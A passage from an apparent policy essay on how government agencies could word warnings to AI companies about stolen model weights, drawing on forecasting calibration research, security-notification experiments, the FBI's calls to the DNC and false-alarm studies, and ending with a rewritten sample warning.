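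These analysts were underconfident, meaning events they thought probable happened more often than they had estimated. The bias was stronger for hard questions and for those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their judgments to managers and sceptical readers. The researchers could greatly reduce the errors by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 60% to 75% and 75% to 90%.

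In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) again found that analysts were underconfident in 2,013 forecasts that used probability words. They found no sign that the analysts did well mainly because the topics were easy, but they excluded another 1,609 forecasts as too vague.

Neither study covers judgments like the one in the example warning, so it would be too simple for an executive to adjust a formal assessment upward and an official's offhand remark downward. The Canadian data left out explanations of past or current events, which made up a quarter of all the judgments in the reports, and forecasts whose outcomes were unclear. A judgment that someone stole a company's weights this autumn explains a past event, and its truth may never become clear. Friedman's survey did cover existing facts, but ones that the researcher could look up.

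Other agencies may also have different biases. Friedman cites two studies of US forecasts and judgments. In one, 199 judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first but later improved. In the other, 99 forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. Mandel and Barnes advise other intelligence organisations to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. Even then, a mathematical result in *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) casts doubt on whether past errors can be used to correct new probabilities at all.

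The agency may also have already corrected for overconfidence. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that telling analysts to beware of overconfidence without first measuring their bias may make them underconfident. If an agency trained its analysts this way and the company then lowered their estimates again, the estimates would become less accurate.

People become well calibrated mainly through feedback. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* gives weather forecasters as an example of well-calibrated experts. A forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow will soon know whether it rained. An analyst who says a theft is 70% likely may not find out for years, or ever, so there is less reason to trust the analyst's exact number.

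The company can still check whether a correction would change its decision. If the analysts' estimate is 75%, the Canadian correction would raise it to 90%, while a correction based on Friedman's survey would lower it to about 55%. Rebuilding the servers is worthwhile at either figure because its threshold is 40%, but rushing out the next model, with a threshold of 80%, is worthwhile only at 90%. Before spending that $120 million, the executive would want to know how often the agency's "likely" judgments have proved true. The agency may not have that figure. Friedman notes that the US intelligence community has traditionally resisted collecting such data for fear of exposing its analysts to excessive criticism.

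## Whether wording changes what people and firms do

Misreading a word does harm only when it changes what someone does. An executive who reads "likely" as 50% and one who reads it as 70% will make the same decision if both figures are above the threshold for acting. To look for changes in behaviour, some researchers gave people hypothetical decisions and varied how they stated the odds. Others sent real notices to organisations with security flaws, varied the messages, and counted how many recipients fixed the problem.

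### Risky decisions with numbers and with words

The Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages on some of its judgments in the 1970s, but in a 2015 memorandum it told analysts that it did not condone their use. Many opponents of numerical estimates worry that numbers make a guess look rigorous and so encourage leaders to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this worry in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. If it is justified, people who see numbers should support risky actions more readily, react more strongly to both good and bad odds, or be less willing to wait for more information.

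The researchers gave three invented cases to 208 officials at the US National War College, mostly military officers, and to 1,458 people recruited online. The cases were a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Each participant saw the odds either in words or in percentages. In one version of the hostage case, some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain Syrian compound, and others that there was a 65% chance. Participants then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale. Another 199 officials, at Air University, judged only that version of the hostage case.

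| Participants | Case | Change in support for acting when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| War College officials | All three | –0.10 (not significant) |
| War College officials | Hostages, "likely" or 65% | –0.92 |
| Air University officials | Hostages, "likely" or 65% | –0.81 |
| Online participants | All three | –0.45 |
| Online participants | Hostages, "likely" or 65% | –0.98 |

Where numbers had a clear effect, they made people more cautious. The Air University officials also became more willing to wait. Their average support for gathering more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers.

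The evidence from the War College is weaker. Across all three cases, the officials' support for acting fell by only a tenth of a point, which could easily be chance. The hostage case in the table is also just one of nine versions that the researchers tested there. But the same version produced a similar drop in the other two groups, so the drop in the hostage case is probably not due to chance.

Friedman and colleagues don't know why numbers had this effect. People may have thought harder about the risks, or they may simply dislike basing decisions on numbers. Officials who saw "likely" may also have imagined a higher chance than those who saw "65%", since readers of intelligence reports in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues took "likely" to mean 73% on average. That can't easily explain everything, because numbers also lowered online participants' support, by 0.78 points, when they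 replaced "even chance" with the equivalent 50% for the hostages' presence. Those participants may still have misread other words in the case.

It is hard to say what this means for a company, because acting was the riskier choice in the experiment, whereas waiting may be riskier after a warning of weight theft. An executive who read "67%" instead of "likely" might sensibly hesitate to rush out the next model at a cost of $120 million. But it would be a mistake if the executive also hesitated to take the servers offline while a thief was still copying the file. The experiment did not include a decision in which delay was so dangerous.

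### Analysts who had to give a number

The War College officials also made their own estimates, as did a separate group of 1,561 people online. They answered 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages, and others chose from seven words or phrases ranging from "remote" to "almost certain".

Officials who gave percentages did 14% worse on a standard measure of error than those who used words, and online participants who gave percentages did 11% worse. They did worse because they were overconfident. The officials' percentages were 26 points away from 50% on average, while their words corresponded to estimates only 19 points away. Someone who is nearly sure may write "95%" without much thought, but could express the same feeling with "very likely" and commit to less.

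To compare the two groups, the researchers had to convert the words into numbers, and the size of the gap depends on how they did it. With two other conversions, the gap shrank to between 6% and 8% for officials. The gap also came mainly from the least accurate participants. Those who did better than the median showed no significant difference between words and numbers.

Friedman and colleagues expect professional analysts to suffer less from this problem, because they have more training and more reason to be careful. Mandel and Barnes's study of Canadian analysts supports this, since the analysts used numbers in their drafts and were underconfident. But if an executive asks an official over the phone what "likely" means as a percentage and the official improvises, the answer may well be more extreme than the analysts' estimate.

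### Notices about security flaws

In a notification experiment, researchers scan the internet for systems with a flaw, send different messages to randomly chosen groups of their owners, and scan again to see who has fixed it. They usually send one group no message, for comparison. Unlike a survey, this measures what organisations do.

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, notified thousands of organisations of three problems: industrial control equipment that outsiders could reach over the internet, apparent gaps in firewalls, and servers that attackers were using to flood other sites with traffic. The researchers emailed some network operators directly. For others, they sent the information to national computer emergency teams or to the American team, US-CERT, to pass on. Li (2019), in *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale*, gives the share of contacts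 that had fixed at least one machine two days later:

| Route of the notice | Firewall gaps | Industrial equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed email to the operator | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Through national teams | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Through US-CERT | 1.4% | 1.0% |

After two weeks, operators who had received detailed emails were 2.4 times as likely as the comparison group to have fixed a firewall gap, and three times as likely to have secured industrial equipment. But even the best message got at most 18% of recipients to fix anything, and many of those left other machines exposed. No message made a detectable difference for the servers used in flooding attacks, whose operators had received many such notices before.

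*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020), a German study, reported much higher rates for a different kind of flaw. The researchers collected contact details by hand for the owners of 4,754 websites that used Google Analytics, a visitor-tracking tool, without a privacy setting that data protection law required. They varied who sent the message, whether it came by letter or email, and what reason it gave for fixing the setting. The table shows how many owners had fixed it about a month later, before any reminders.

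| Element | Version | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | University law group | 45.0% |
| | Private citizen | 40.1% |
| | University computer science group | 38.6% |
| Medium | Letter | 44.4% |
| | Email | 33.7% |
| Reason given | Breach of the law, with possible fines | 49.9% |
| | Breach of the law | 43.4% |
| | Visitors' privacy | 30.4% |
| No message | | 7.0% |

By the end of the study, after a reminder, 56.6% of the notified owners had fixed the setting, compared with 9.2% of the others. The rate was highest, at 76.3%, for letters from the law group that mentioned fines, and lowest, at 33.9%, for emails from the computer scientists about visitors' privacy. Seven months later, about 95% of the repaired sites still had the correct setting.

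### Wording, channel, sender and detail

The reason given for fixing the setting made the largest difference in the German experiment, almost 20 percentage points between the extremes. This is an effect of wording in the sense that the flaw was the same, but the messages that mentioned fines also gave owners new information about what could happen to them, whereas replacing "likely" with "67%" restates the same information. In an earlier experiment that Maass and colleagues describe, researchers explained website flaws either by their effect on users or by their technical background, and found no significant difference. Both versions mentioned that browsers might block visitors from the site, so owners had the same incentive either way.

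Stronger incentives do seem to work. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) found that quarantine, in which an internet provider restricts a customer's connection until the customer fixes the flaw, was more effective than email. Incentives can also be too strong. Websites risk liability if they ignore copyright complaints, so they sometimes remove material even when the complaint is wrong.

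Wording can affect only the people who read the message. In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), researchers sent 35,832 reports of flaws in web applications, but only 5.8% reached their recipients. About 40% of the owners who read a report then fixed the flaw. At those rates, 1,000 reports would reach 58 owners and lead to about 23 repairs. Better wording that persuaded 60% of readers instead of 40% would raise the number of repairs to about 35. Doubling the number of readers with the same wording would raise it to about 46, if the new readers were as willing to fix the flaw as the old ones.

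The route through US-CERT failed in much the same way. Li suspects that US-CERT never forwarded the reports, in which case the operators may never have seen them. One national team that should have received the reports from US-CERT said it had not. An agency's warning to an AI company could similarly fail to reach the security team if it went to a general inbox, or to an employee who was not allowed to discuss it with that team.

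The sender made a smaller difference, about six points between the law group and the computer scientists, and it had little or no effect in three earlier experiments. Owners rated the private citizen's message the least trustworthy but acted on it about as often as on the computer scientists'. Maass and colleagues suggest that recipients care about whether the sender could make trouble for them. Some may have feared that a stranger who paid to mail a letter was preparing to sue.

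Evidence on whether technical detail helps is mixed. Two days after Li and colleagues' notices, detailed emails had produced over 50% more repairs than short ones, but the gap narrowed over the following days and was not statistically significant. Detailed emails did reduce requests for more information. Of the 23 people who wrote back with one, 15 had received a short email without a link, and only three a detailed one.

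Mirian (2023) reports a far larger effect. The share of flaws that system administrators patched rose from 3% to 78% after their notices were redesigned. The old notices did not list the flaws, so administrators had to look them up. The new ones covered one flaw at a time, listed the affected machines and gave steps to take. The study compared patching before and after the redesign, which changed several things at once, so other causes may account for part of the rise. Some contacts were also much better at patching than others. Even so, the result suggests that the amount of work a notice leaves to its reader can matter a great deal.

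### What carries over to a theft warning

The researchers had scanned the machines and presented the flaws as facts, without probability words, so these experiments can't show whether a company would respond differently to "likely" and "very likely". The notices went to website owners and network staff rather than AI company executives, so any conclusion about how a chief executive would respond to the example warning is an inference.

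Recipients could also check the warning with a free online tool from Maass and colleagues, which showed whether the privacy setting was on. About 47% of the notified owners used it, as did 68% of those who had fixed the setting by the end. When asked why they had trusted the message, almost a third of the owners who answered mentioned that they could verify it. This doesn't prove that the tool caused the repairs, because keen owners would be more likely both to use it and to fix the setting. An earlier experiment found that offering a tool made no significant difference.

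An AI company has no scanner that can confirm a theft of model weights. Recipients sometimes dispute warnings even about flaws that scanners can detect. Twelve of the operators whom Li and colleagues told about firewall gaps disputed the claim. Six said the gap was deliberate, five said the address no longer belonged to the same machine, and one said the machine was a decoy for attackers. An executive could dispute a theft warning with less evidence and would be much harder to refute.

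The repairs were also quick. A quarter of the website owners who used the tool and fixed the setting did so within about three minutes of their first check. Replacing passwords after a theft warning is a somewhat similar task, so the repair rates for simple flaws might be a rough guide to how often it would happen. They are very little help in predicting whether a company would spend $20 million on rebuilding its servers.

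The findings on speed may carry over better. In both experiments, most recipients who acted did so within about a week, and after five days the operators with firewall gaps were fixing them no faster than operators who had received no notice. Organisations seem to act on a notice soon after it arrives or not at all, so an executive who puts a warning aside until the next board meeting may be less likely to return to it than they expect.

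A follow-up message does not always help. Li and colleagues sent a second notice to operators who had not reacted to the first, and it made no difference. The German reminders did help, possibly because some owners had tried to fix the setting and failed. Because of an error, all the owners who had received letters from the law group got a reminder that mentioned fines, even if their first letter had not. Among owners who had still done nothing, 45% of those whose first letter had mentioned fines then fixed the setting, compared with about 30% of those whose first letter had not.

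The researchers have no firm explanation, but they noticed that some recipients had begun to recognise the letters and stopped reading them closely. If executives do the same, nobody at the company might notice when an agency raises its judgment from "likely" to "very likely" in a second message.

### How firms respond to official notices

The cyber-defence agency CISA warns organisations about flaws that ransomware gangs exploit to encrypt victims' files and demand payment. In 2023 it sent 1,754 of these warnings, and 852 (49%) led to a repair, another protective step or the removal of the device from the internet, according to Radesky, Kennelley and Marquardt in *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities*.

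Those steps followed the warnings, but some of the 852 devices would have gone offline or received updates anyway. CISA gives no figure for similar organisations that it did not warn. In the German experiment, 9% of owners fixed their sites without a message. Even if the background rate for CISA's devices was twice that, the warnings would still have had a large effect, but nobody can work out the background rate from the published figure.

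These warnings have most of the features that the example warning lacks. According to CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)*, they give the device's manufacturer and model, its internet address, how the agency found the flaw and how to fix it. Regional staff deliver them by telephone or email and may help with the repair. Even so, about half of the recipients had not acted when the agency checked.

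Another CISA programme is closer to a theft warning, because the agency tells organisations that an intruder is already inside. Ransomware gangs often wait after breaking in before they encrypt or steal anything, and CISA tries to reach the victim before they do. It counted 3,368 of these pre-ransomware notifications in the programme's first two years, 2,131 of them in 2024. The total has since passed 4,300, according to *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* (DeGrazia).

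These counts of messages sent do not show how many recipients acted in time. SecurityWeek's *CISA Gets Proactive With New Pre-Ransomware Alerts* reported that "many" of the first 60 or so organisations had stopped the attack before losing data. DeGrazia gives an estimate of $9 billion in damage potentially prevented, or about $2.1 million per notification. Radesky and colleagues put the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack at $1.85 million. At that cost, saving $9 billion would require preventing nearly 4,900 attacks, more than the number of notifications. The $9 billion estimate may include losses to other people, such as a hospital's patients, but it looks more like an upper limit than a measurement.

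The recipient of a pre-ransomware notification also has an unusually clear choice. The intruder is still in the network, the damage has not happened yet, and a victim who does nothing will probably find out within days that the warning was right. A company whose weights have already been stolen may never get that confirmation.

The programme depended heavily on David Stern, who led it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he resigned on 19 December 2025 after the Department of Homeland Security ordered him to move to another agency or leave, and called this a major setback. Better wording in notices would not make up for losing the people who deliver them.

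### The FBI's calls to the Democratic National Committee

A well-known failure of a government warning began in September 2015, when FBI agent Adrian Hawkins telephoned the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party's national organisation. According to a New York Times account published in December 2016, the switchboard transferred him to the help desk. He told Yared Tamene, a technical contractor there, that hackers known as "the Dukes", whom the FBI linked to the Russian government, had compromised at least one DNC computer.

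Tamene looked up the Dukes online and briefly searched the computer logs, but found nothing. He was not sure that Hawkins worked for the FBI, and wrote in an internal memo that he could not tell whether the call was a prank. Hawkins kept calling over the following weeks, and for a time Tamene did not call back because he had nothing to report. In November Hawkins warned him more specifically that one of the committee's computers was sending information to Russia. The committee's leaders did not learn how serious the intrusion was until April 2016, after its technical staff had installed better monitoring tools. By then a second group of Russian hackers had broken in, and the material it stole became public during the election campaign.

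Hawkins described the break-in as a fact and named the culprits, a stronger claim than the one in the example warning, so uncertain language was not the main problem. The first call lacked detail that Tamene could use, such as which computer to examine. The channel was also poor, because a telephone call to a help desk gave the recipient no proof of the caller's identity and left a warning about a foreign intelligence service with someone who had little authority to respond to it. The FBI's headquarters was a short walk away, but months passed before the two sides met in person.

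Some of the website owners in Germany handled the same doubt better. At least 32 contacted the researchers to ask whether the message was real, and they often looked up an address or phone number instead of using the one in the message. Tamene could have called the FBI's public number. CISA seems to expect such doubts, since its page on ransomware warnings tells recipients how to confirm that a caller works for the agency.

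This is a single case, and the people who gave their accounts afterwards had reason to defend what they had done. A leading AI developer also has a larger security team than the DNC had and probably knows some officials by name, so it would be less likely to mistake an FBI call for a prank. But its staff could easily do what Tamene did. He searched briefly, found nothing and took this as a reason to do no more, although the intruders were in the network all along.

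Precise, credible warnings can also fail to prompt action. If David Sacks's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak is accurate, Anthropic knew who had sent the warning and had something specific to test, but decided not to act.

### False alarms

Officials sometimes withhold a doubtful warning because they fear that a false alarm will make people ignore the next warning. The best evidence on whether false alarms have this effect comes from weather warnings, which are frequent enough to study and soon prove right or wrong.

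Some evidence supports the fear that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. In a 2009 study of US tornadoes, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared areas with different records of false alarms. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people. The obvious explanation is that residents had stopped taking shelter, but the study counted casualties and did not observe what people did.

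Joseph Trainor and colleagues surveyed residents for a 2015 study and found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves after a warning. But people's impressions of how often warnings were false did not match the official record or predict how they responded. If people ignore warnings because they remember earlier mistakes, those impressions should have mattered more, so something else about the counties may explain part of the pattern.

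Other evidence suggests people are fairly forgiving of false alarms. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether they evacuated. Residents generally judged the danger for themselves, using several sources of information. They may also see a storm that turns away at the last moment as a lucky escape rather than a forecasting mistake.

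Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect of false alarms in a 2015 experiment. Over many simulated nights, participants decided whether to pay for salt on a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. A computer gave them advice, with more false alarms for some participants than for others. Those who received the most false alarms followed the advice less and made worse decisions. A modest reduction in false alarms did not help significantly, but adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved both compliance and decisions. If the night turns out mild, people who were told there was a 30% chance of freezing have less reason to feel misled than people who were told only to salt the roads.

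These studies suggest that many false alarms can weaken the response to later warnings, but that one or two probably do little harm. This is a reason not to withhold a well-founded warning of weight theft merely because it might be wrong. A company is unlikely to receive enough of these warnings to start ignoring them, but its security staff also receive many automated alerts and may treat a warning that resembles one as just another alert. Two operators of servers used in flooding attacks asked Li and colleagues not to write again unless there was a real attack.

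The problem could be worse for theft warnings than for weather warnings, because everyone can see whether a tornado came, but a skilled thief could leave no trace. A company that searches its logs and finds nothing may conclude that the warning was a false alarm, and could lose trust in the agency even if all its warnings were correct.

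## How a warning could be worded better

Existing rules for US analysts call for much of what the example warning lacks. The table lists six possible additions, the problem each would solve, and whether ODNI's directive, ICD 203, calls for it.

| Addition | Problem it would solve | In ICD 203? |
|---|---|---|
| A number or range beside "likely" | Readers guess what the word means | No, only a word from the table |
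| A separate probability for each claim | Readers can't tell which claim is in doubt | Only indirectly, through a demand for unambiguous wording |
| What the confidence rests on | "Moderate" could mean one good source or several poor ones | Yes |
| When more evidence is due | The company can't tell whether to wait | No, though analysts should identify gaps |
| Signs that would change the judgment | The company doesn't know what to look for | Yes, where appropriate |
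| Alternative explanations | Readers overrate the only possibility they hear | Yes, particularly when uncertainty is significant |

The directive also requires analysts to explain how a judgment differs from their earlier ones. An analyst following this rule would point out in a second warning that the judgment had changed from "likely" to "very likely", which a busy executive might otherwise miss.

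In 1974 a Pentagon official wrote that readers of intelligence would ideally see the evidence and draw their own conclusions, but that where this was impossible they needed "a well defined statement of the uncertainty". An AI company that can't see the classified evidence behind a warning needs the same thing. Marchio, who recounts this history, concludes that identifying the basis for a judgment matters more than whether its uncertainty is expressed in words or numbers.

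Michael Morell, later deputy director of the CIA, thought the analysts' biggest mistake in the Iraq estimates was failing to ask rigorously how confident they were, not reaching the wrong conclusion. According to *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, the published reports did not make clear how far that conclusion depended on the analysts' prior beliefs. In a warning, a clause beginning with "because", as in the model sentence from the National Intelligence University (2024), could reveal such dependence. Counting sources would not show it, since one decisive source can justify a judgment, just as one credible eyewitness can justify a conviction.

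### The case for numbers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate the plan. They privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told him in writing that it had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the evaluation, expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable odds. Sixteen years later, Gray still regretted that he hadn't insisted on figures.

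In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tell this story and then measure how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are put in vague terms. Their data, from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, contain 888,328 numerical forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

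The researchers scored each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, so lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band and scored it again. Under ICD 203, for example, 57% and 78% both became 67.5%. The table shows how much the average error grew.

| Forecasters | ICD 203's seven bands | Three bands | Two bands |
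|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| "Superforecasters", the top 2% | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The three bands stand for confidence levels, which analysts often use in place of a probability. The two bands stand for "we judge" with no qualifier, which implies only that a claim is more likely true than false. The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their original errors were so small. A 98% forecast that comes true scores 0.0004. Rounding it to 83%, the midpoint of the top third, makes that score about 70 times worse.

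The official words therefore lost very little for most forecasters. The study gives a strong reason to include a probability word in every warning, and a weaker reason to add a number. But the calculation assumes that readers interpret each word as the midpoint of its official range, and Wintle and colleagues found that many don't. The main benefit of a number is probably that the writer and the reader have the same probability in mind, and the tournament study did not measure that benefit.

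The tournament also covered only future events, and forecasters made their forecasts on average 76 days before the answer was known. Friedman and colleagues expected judgments about past or present facts to be easier to make precisely, but had no data to show it. A suspected theft is a past event, so the tournament's figures may not apply to it.

Whether a number would help the company depends on the word it accompanies. The four measures considered earlier for a completed theft had action thresholds of 5%, 25%, 40% and 80%. None of these lies strictly inside the "likely" band, so the word alone is nearly enough to decide what to do. But the "unlikely" band runs from 20% to 45% and contains two of them. A company told that theft was "unlikely" would need a number to decide whether it had reached the 25% threshold for isolating its remaining secrets or the 40% threshold for rebuilding its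 servers.

### Objections to numbers

The oldest complaint about numerical probabilities is false precision. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading intelligence textbook, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". In the tournament, the average superforecaster could reliably divide the probability scale into about 11 bands, each roughly nine points wide, so 60% and 70% usually meant different things. By that measure, 67% would be too precise, but "about 70%" would not. Without prompting, the forecasters gave multiples of five about three-quarters of the time.

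Vague wording can also mislead. Issues in Science and Technology describes climate forecasts so imprecise that readers inferred more confidence than the scientists intended.

The objection to numerical estimates is partly right, because the War College officials whom Friedman and colleagues tested were more overconfident when they used numbers than when they used words. An agency should therefore agree on its figure before it sends the warning.

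Supporters of numerical probabilities disagree about whether to give a single figure or a range. In his book *War and Chance*, Jeffrey Friedman asks for "75 percent" rather than "70 to 85 percent", according to a review by a CIA analyst using the pen name Heard (2019). Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that analysts can always condense a range into one clearer estimate. Mandel and Irwin suggest giving only the analyst's own range, which need not match any official band. A company can use the single figure to judge whether a security measure is worth its cost, and the range to see how far reasonable analysts might differ.

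Analysts also fear blame. Dhami (2018) reports in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* that Canadian analysts worried managers would use numbers to score their performance. If a general gives a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses, the defeat alone can't show whether the general judged poorly or was unlucky. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* gives this example and the usual remedy of judging many estimates together. *Assessing estimative accuracy* adds that such scoring would let analysts earn credit and let Congress examine patterns instead of isolated failures. Vagueness offers less protection than analysts may hope, since Friedman argues that past critics blamed them as often for not engaging seriously with uncertainty as for being too specific.

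For weight theft, though, the fear is reasonable. An agency may never learn whether most of its theft judgments were right, so it can't build a track record to defend itself with. If it put the chance of theft from one company at 30% and the stolen model later appeared in public, people would remember that figure.

A third objection is that analysts prefer words, which come more naturally. Of 379 declassified US intelligence estimates from 1964 to 1994 that Dhami discusses, only 4% contained numerical probabilities, and 18% gave no assessment of the uncertainty in their forecasts. But analysts differ in the words they choose. In one study, 119 CIA analysts used 170 different phrases to describe the chance of a spinner stopping on red.

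Analysts who prefer words may still be able to use numbers. In the tournament, education and numeracy did little to predict who could make fine distinctions, while an hour of training and working in a team both helped. Analysts' preference for words is a good reason to train them before requiring numbers, but not to omit numbers from a warning. An agency can also print the word and the number together.

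The need to protect sources is the most serious objection, although it applies more to the other additions than to numbers. A percentage reveals little on its own, but a change in it might reveal more, for example if an estimate jumped from 60% to 97% the day after a secret meeting abroad. An explanation of the evidence, or a date for the next report, could expose a source directly. Analysts can often describe a source's access or possible bias without identifying the source. But sometimes only one person could have known a fact, and then even a vague description is dangerous, so the company has to accept some gaps.

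Heard objects that Friedman says too little about politics. Leaders weigh rivalries, earlier commitments and domestic pressure as well as probabilities. Companies have rivalries and commitments too, and a finance chief and a security chief who agree on a 70% probability may still want different things. This limits how much a number can help, but leaving the number out doesn't make "likely" more useful.

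### The proposal for four broad bands

The former analyst who wrote in The Cipher Brief wants to replace the seven probability bands with four broader ones, including "possible" for chances of 30 to 50%. The analyst argues that four bands would be easier to use, that colleagues would therefore use them more often, and that the broader ranges would make their judgments more accurate.

The first two arguments have some merit. The analyst recalls that most analysts ignore the official table, and if so, a simpler one could bring more of them to a common standard. The analyst also sat through debates over whether to say "likely" or "very likely", and thought "likely" would have been enough for the reader. It might not be enough for the invented company, because its decision on whether to spend $120 million rushing out its next model depends on the difference.

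The argument about accuracy is weaker. A broad range is more often right only because it rules out less. The analyst complains that the present table makes people judge to within five percentage points, but "likely" covers 25 points, and only the two extreme bands are that narrow. The tournament study also found that using fewer bands loses more accuracy, with a loss of 1.9% for seven bands and 11.8% for three. It gives no result for four, but if the bands were equal, the loss would presumably fall between those figures.

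"Possible" would also be an awkward choice, because Kent deliberately left it out of his table and many readers would not take it to express a probability. Ho and colleagues offer a better way to simplify the vocabulary, which is to set the boundaries between terms where people already place them.

Other researchers would avoid both words and numbers. Dhami describes a pie chart whose colours fade where the analyst is less sure, and a tool that translates one person's probability words into another's. The chart couldn't be used in a warning given by telephone, and for the tool to work, someone would have to record what the executive means by such words before the warning arrived.

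### Whether a warning should recommend action

Intelligence analysts are supposed to inform decisions without arguing for a particular policy. Under ODNI's directive, they must not shape an assessment to suit an agenda, but they should address "factors affecting opportunities for action". They can therefore explain that new access keys would shut out an intruder who is using stolen ones, without advising the reader to replace the keys.

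A company also needs advice on how to respond, and an agency responsible for cyber defence can give it. CISA already includes repair instructions in its ransomware warnings. The simplest solution is to put the advice in a separate part of the message and name the agency giving it. An executive would then have less reason to read the word "likely" as a hint about what to do.

The warning should mostly recommend cheap measures. An agency can safely advise almost anyone to change passwords, but it doesn't know what a week offline would cost the company or how soon the company's next model will be ready. If officials want an expensive measure because of the danger to the public, they should say so, since the company's own losses may not justify it.

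The agency may sometimes want the company to hold off on a full response, because a sudden shutdown could alert the intruder and leave the agency unable to monitor the intruder's network. But if the company waits for the agency's benefit, it bears the risk of a second theft. The warning should therefore ask the company openly to wait, and give a date when that request ends.

### Questions a company can put to the sender

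An official who can't discuss sources may still be able to answer questions that need only a number, a date or a yes or no:

- When was the intruder last active? The answer shows whether the theft may still be in progress.
- Did the analysts agree on a number before they wrote "likely"? If not, the official's figure may be a guess.
- If our complete logs showed no large transfer, how far would your estimate fall? A small drop would suggest that the agency has strong evidence of its own.
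- Will you tell us if the estimate goes down? Otherwise the company might keep paying for precautions it no longer needs.
- Whom may we tell? The security team can't search for an intruder it isn't allowed to know about.

A refusal to answer doesn't mean that the evidence is weak, because the agency might have to protect an excellent source most carefully.

### Responses agreed in advance

A company can decide in advance which measures each probability word in a warning will trigger. The plan below uses the invented thresholds for a completed theft and assumes that the measures' savings don't overlap. Each row adds its measures to those in the rows above.

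| Judgment | Response |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance (1–5%) | Keep and search the logs |
| Very unlikely (5–20%) | Replace passwords and access keys |
| Unlikely (20–45%) | Ask for a number, then isolate remaining secrets at 25% and rebuild the servers at 40% |
| Roughly even chance (45–55%) | Complete both of those steps |
| Likely (55–80%) | Prepare to release the next model early |
| Very likely or almost certain (80–99%) | Release it early |

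Under a separate rule, the company would take its servers offline if the chance that a theft was in progress exceeded about 7%. The plan should leave out accusations and dismissals because they need evidence about a particular person.

Agreeing on the plan early makes it harder for executives to interpret "likely" to suit the decision they prefer. It also saves time in the first few days, when organisations are most likely to act on a notice. It is an inference that a plan would help an AI company's leaders in this way.

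The company should also recalculate its thresholds after each major model release, because newer models can reduce the loss from a theft. If they halved it to $250 million, rebuilding would save only $25 million, and its threshold would rise from 40% to 80%. The company may prefer not to tell the sender exactly what each word triggers, because an official who wants the servers offline might then favour the word that leads to a shutdown.

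### The example warning rewritten

In this version, all the added facts and figures are invented.

> We judge that an intruder likely copied the complete weights of the company's newest model between 5 and 25 October (about 70%). In this message, "likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95% and "very unlikely" 5 to 20%. The other explanations we considered are that an intruder entered the network but did not get a complete copy (about 20%), and that nobody entered the network and our information is wrong (about 10%). If an intruder did copy the weights, that intruder was very likely working for a state (about 90%). The last activity we know of was on 25 October, and it is very unlikely that an intruder still has access (about 15%). We have moderate confidence in these judgments because they rest mainly on one source with good access, whose report we cannot confirm. Analysts who have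 read that report put the chance of a complete copy between 55 and 85%. We expect more information by 15 January, which could raise our estimate of 70% to about 90% or lower it to about 30%. A large, unexplained transfer from the servers that hold the weights would also raise it, while complete records showing no such transfer would lower it. The government's cyber-defence agency, not the analysts, advises you to keep all logs from 1 September onwards, replace passwords and access keys, and avoid discussing this message by company email, which an intruder may be able to read. The agency also asks you to call its published number to confirm that this message is genuine, and to tell us what you searched as well as what you found.

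Each change helps the company, but most could cost the sender something:

| Change | Benefit to the company | Possible cost to the sender |
|---|---|---|
| "About 70%", with the words defined | No guessing at "likely" | Critics can quote the figure if it looks wrong |
| Three explanations | Shows that entry is more certain than copying | Reveals doubt about the agency's own source |
| A separate chance of state backing | Keeps the theft apart from the question of who did it | Weakens a public accusation |
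| Dates and current access | Narrows the search and shows whether danger continues | Shows an intruder who reads the message what the agency saw |
| "Because", with the analysts' range | Explains "moderate" | Hints at the source and exposes disagreement |
| Date of the next evidence | Helps the company decide whether to wait | Hints at how the agency collects information, and creates a deadline it may miss |
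| Signs that would change the estimate | Tells the company what to look for | Shows an intruder which traces to erase |
| Separate advice | Gives the company something to do at once | Two agencies have to agree on one message |

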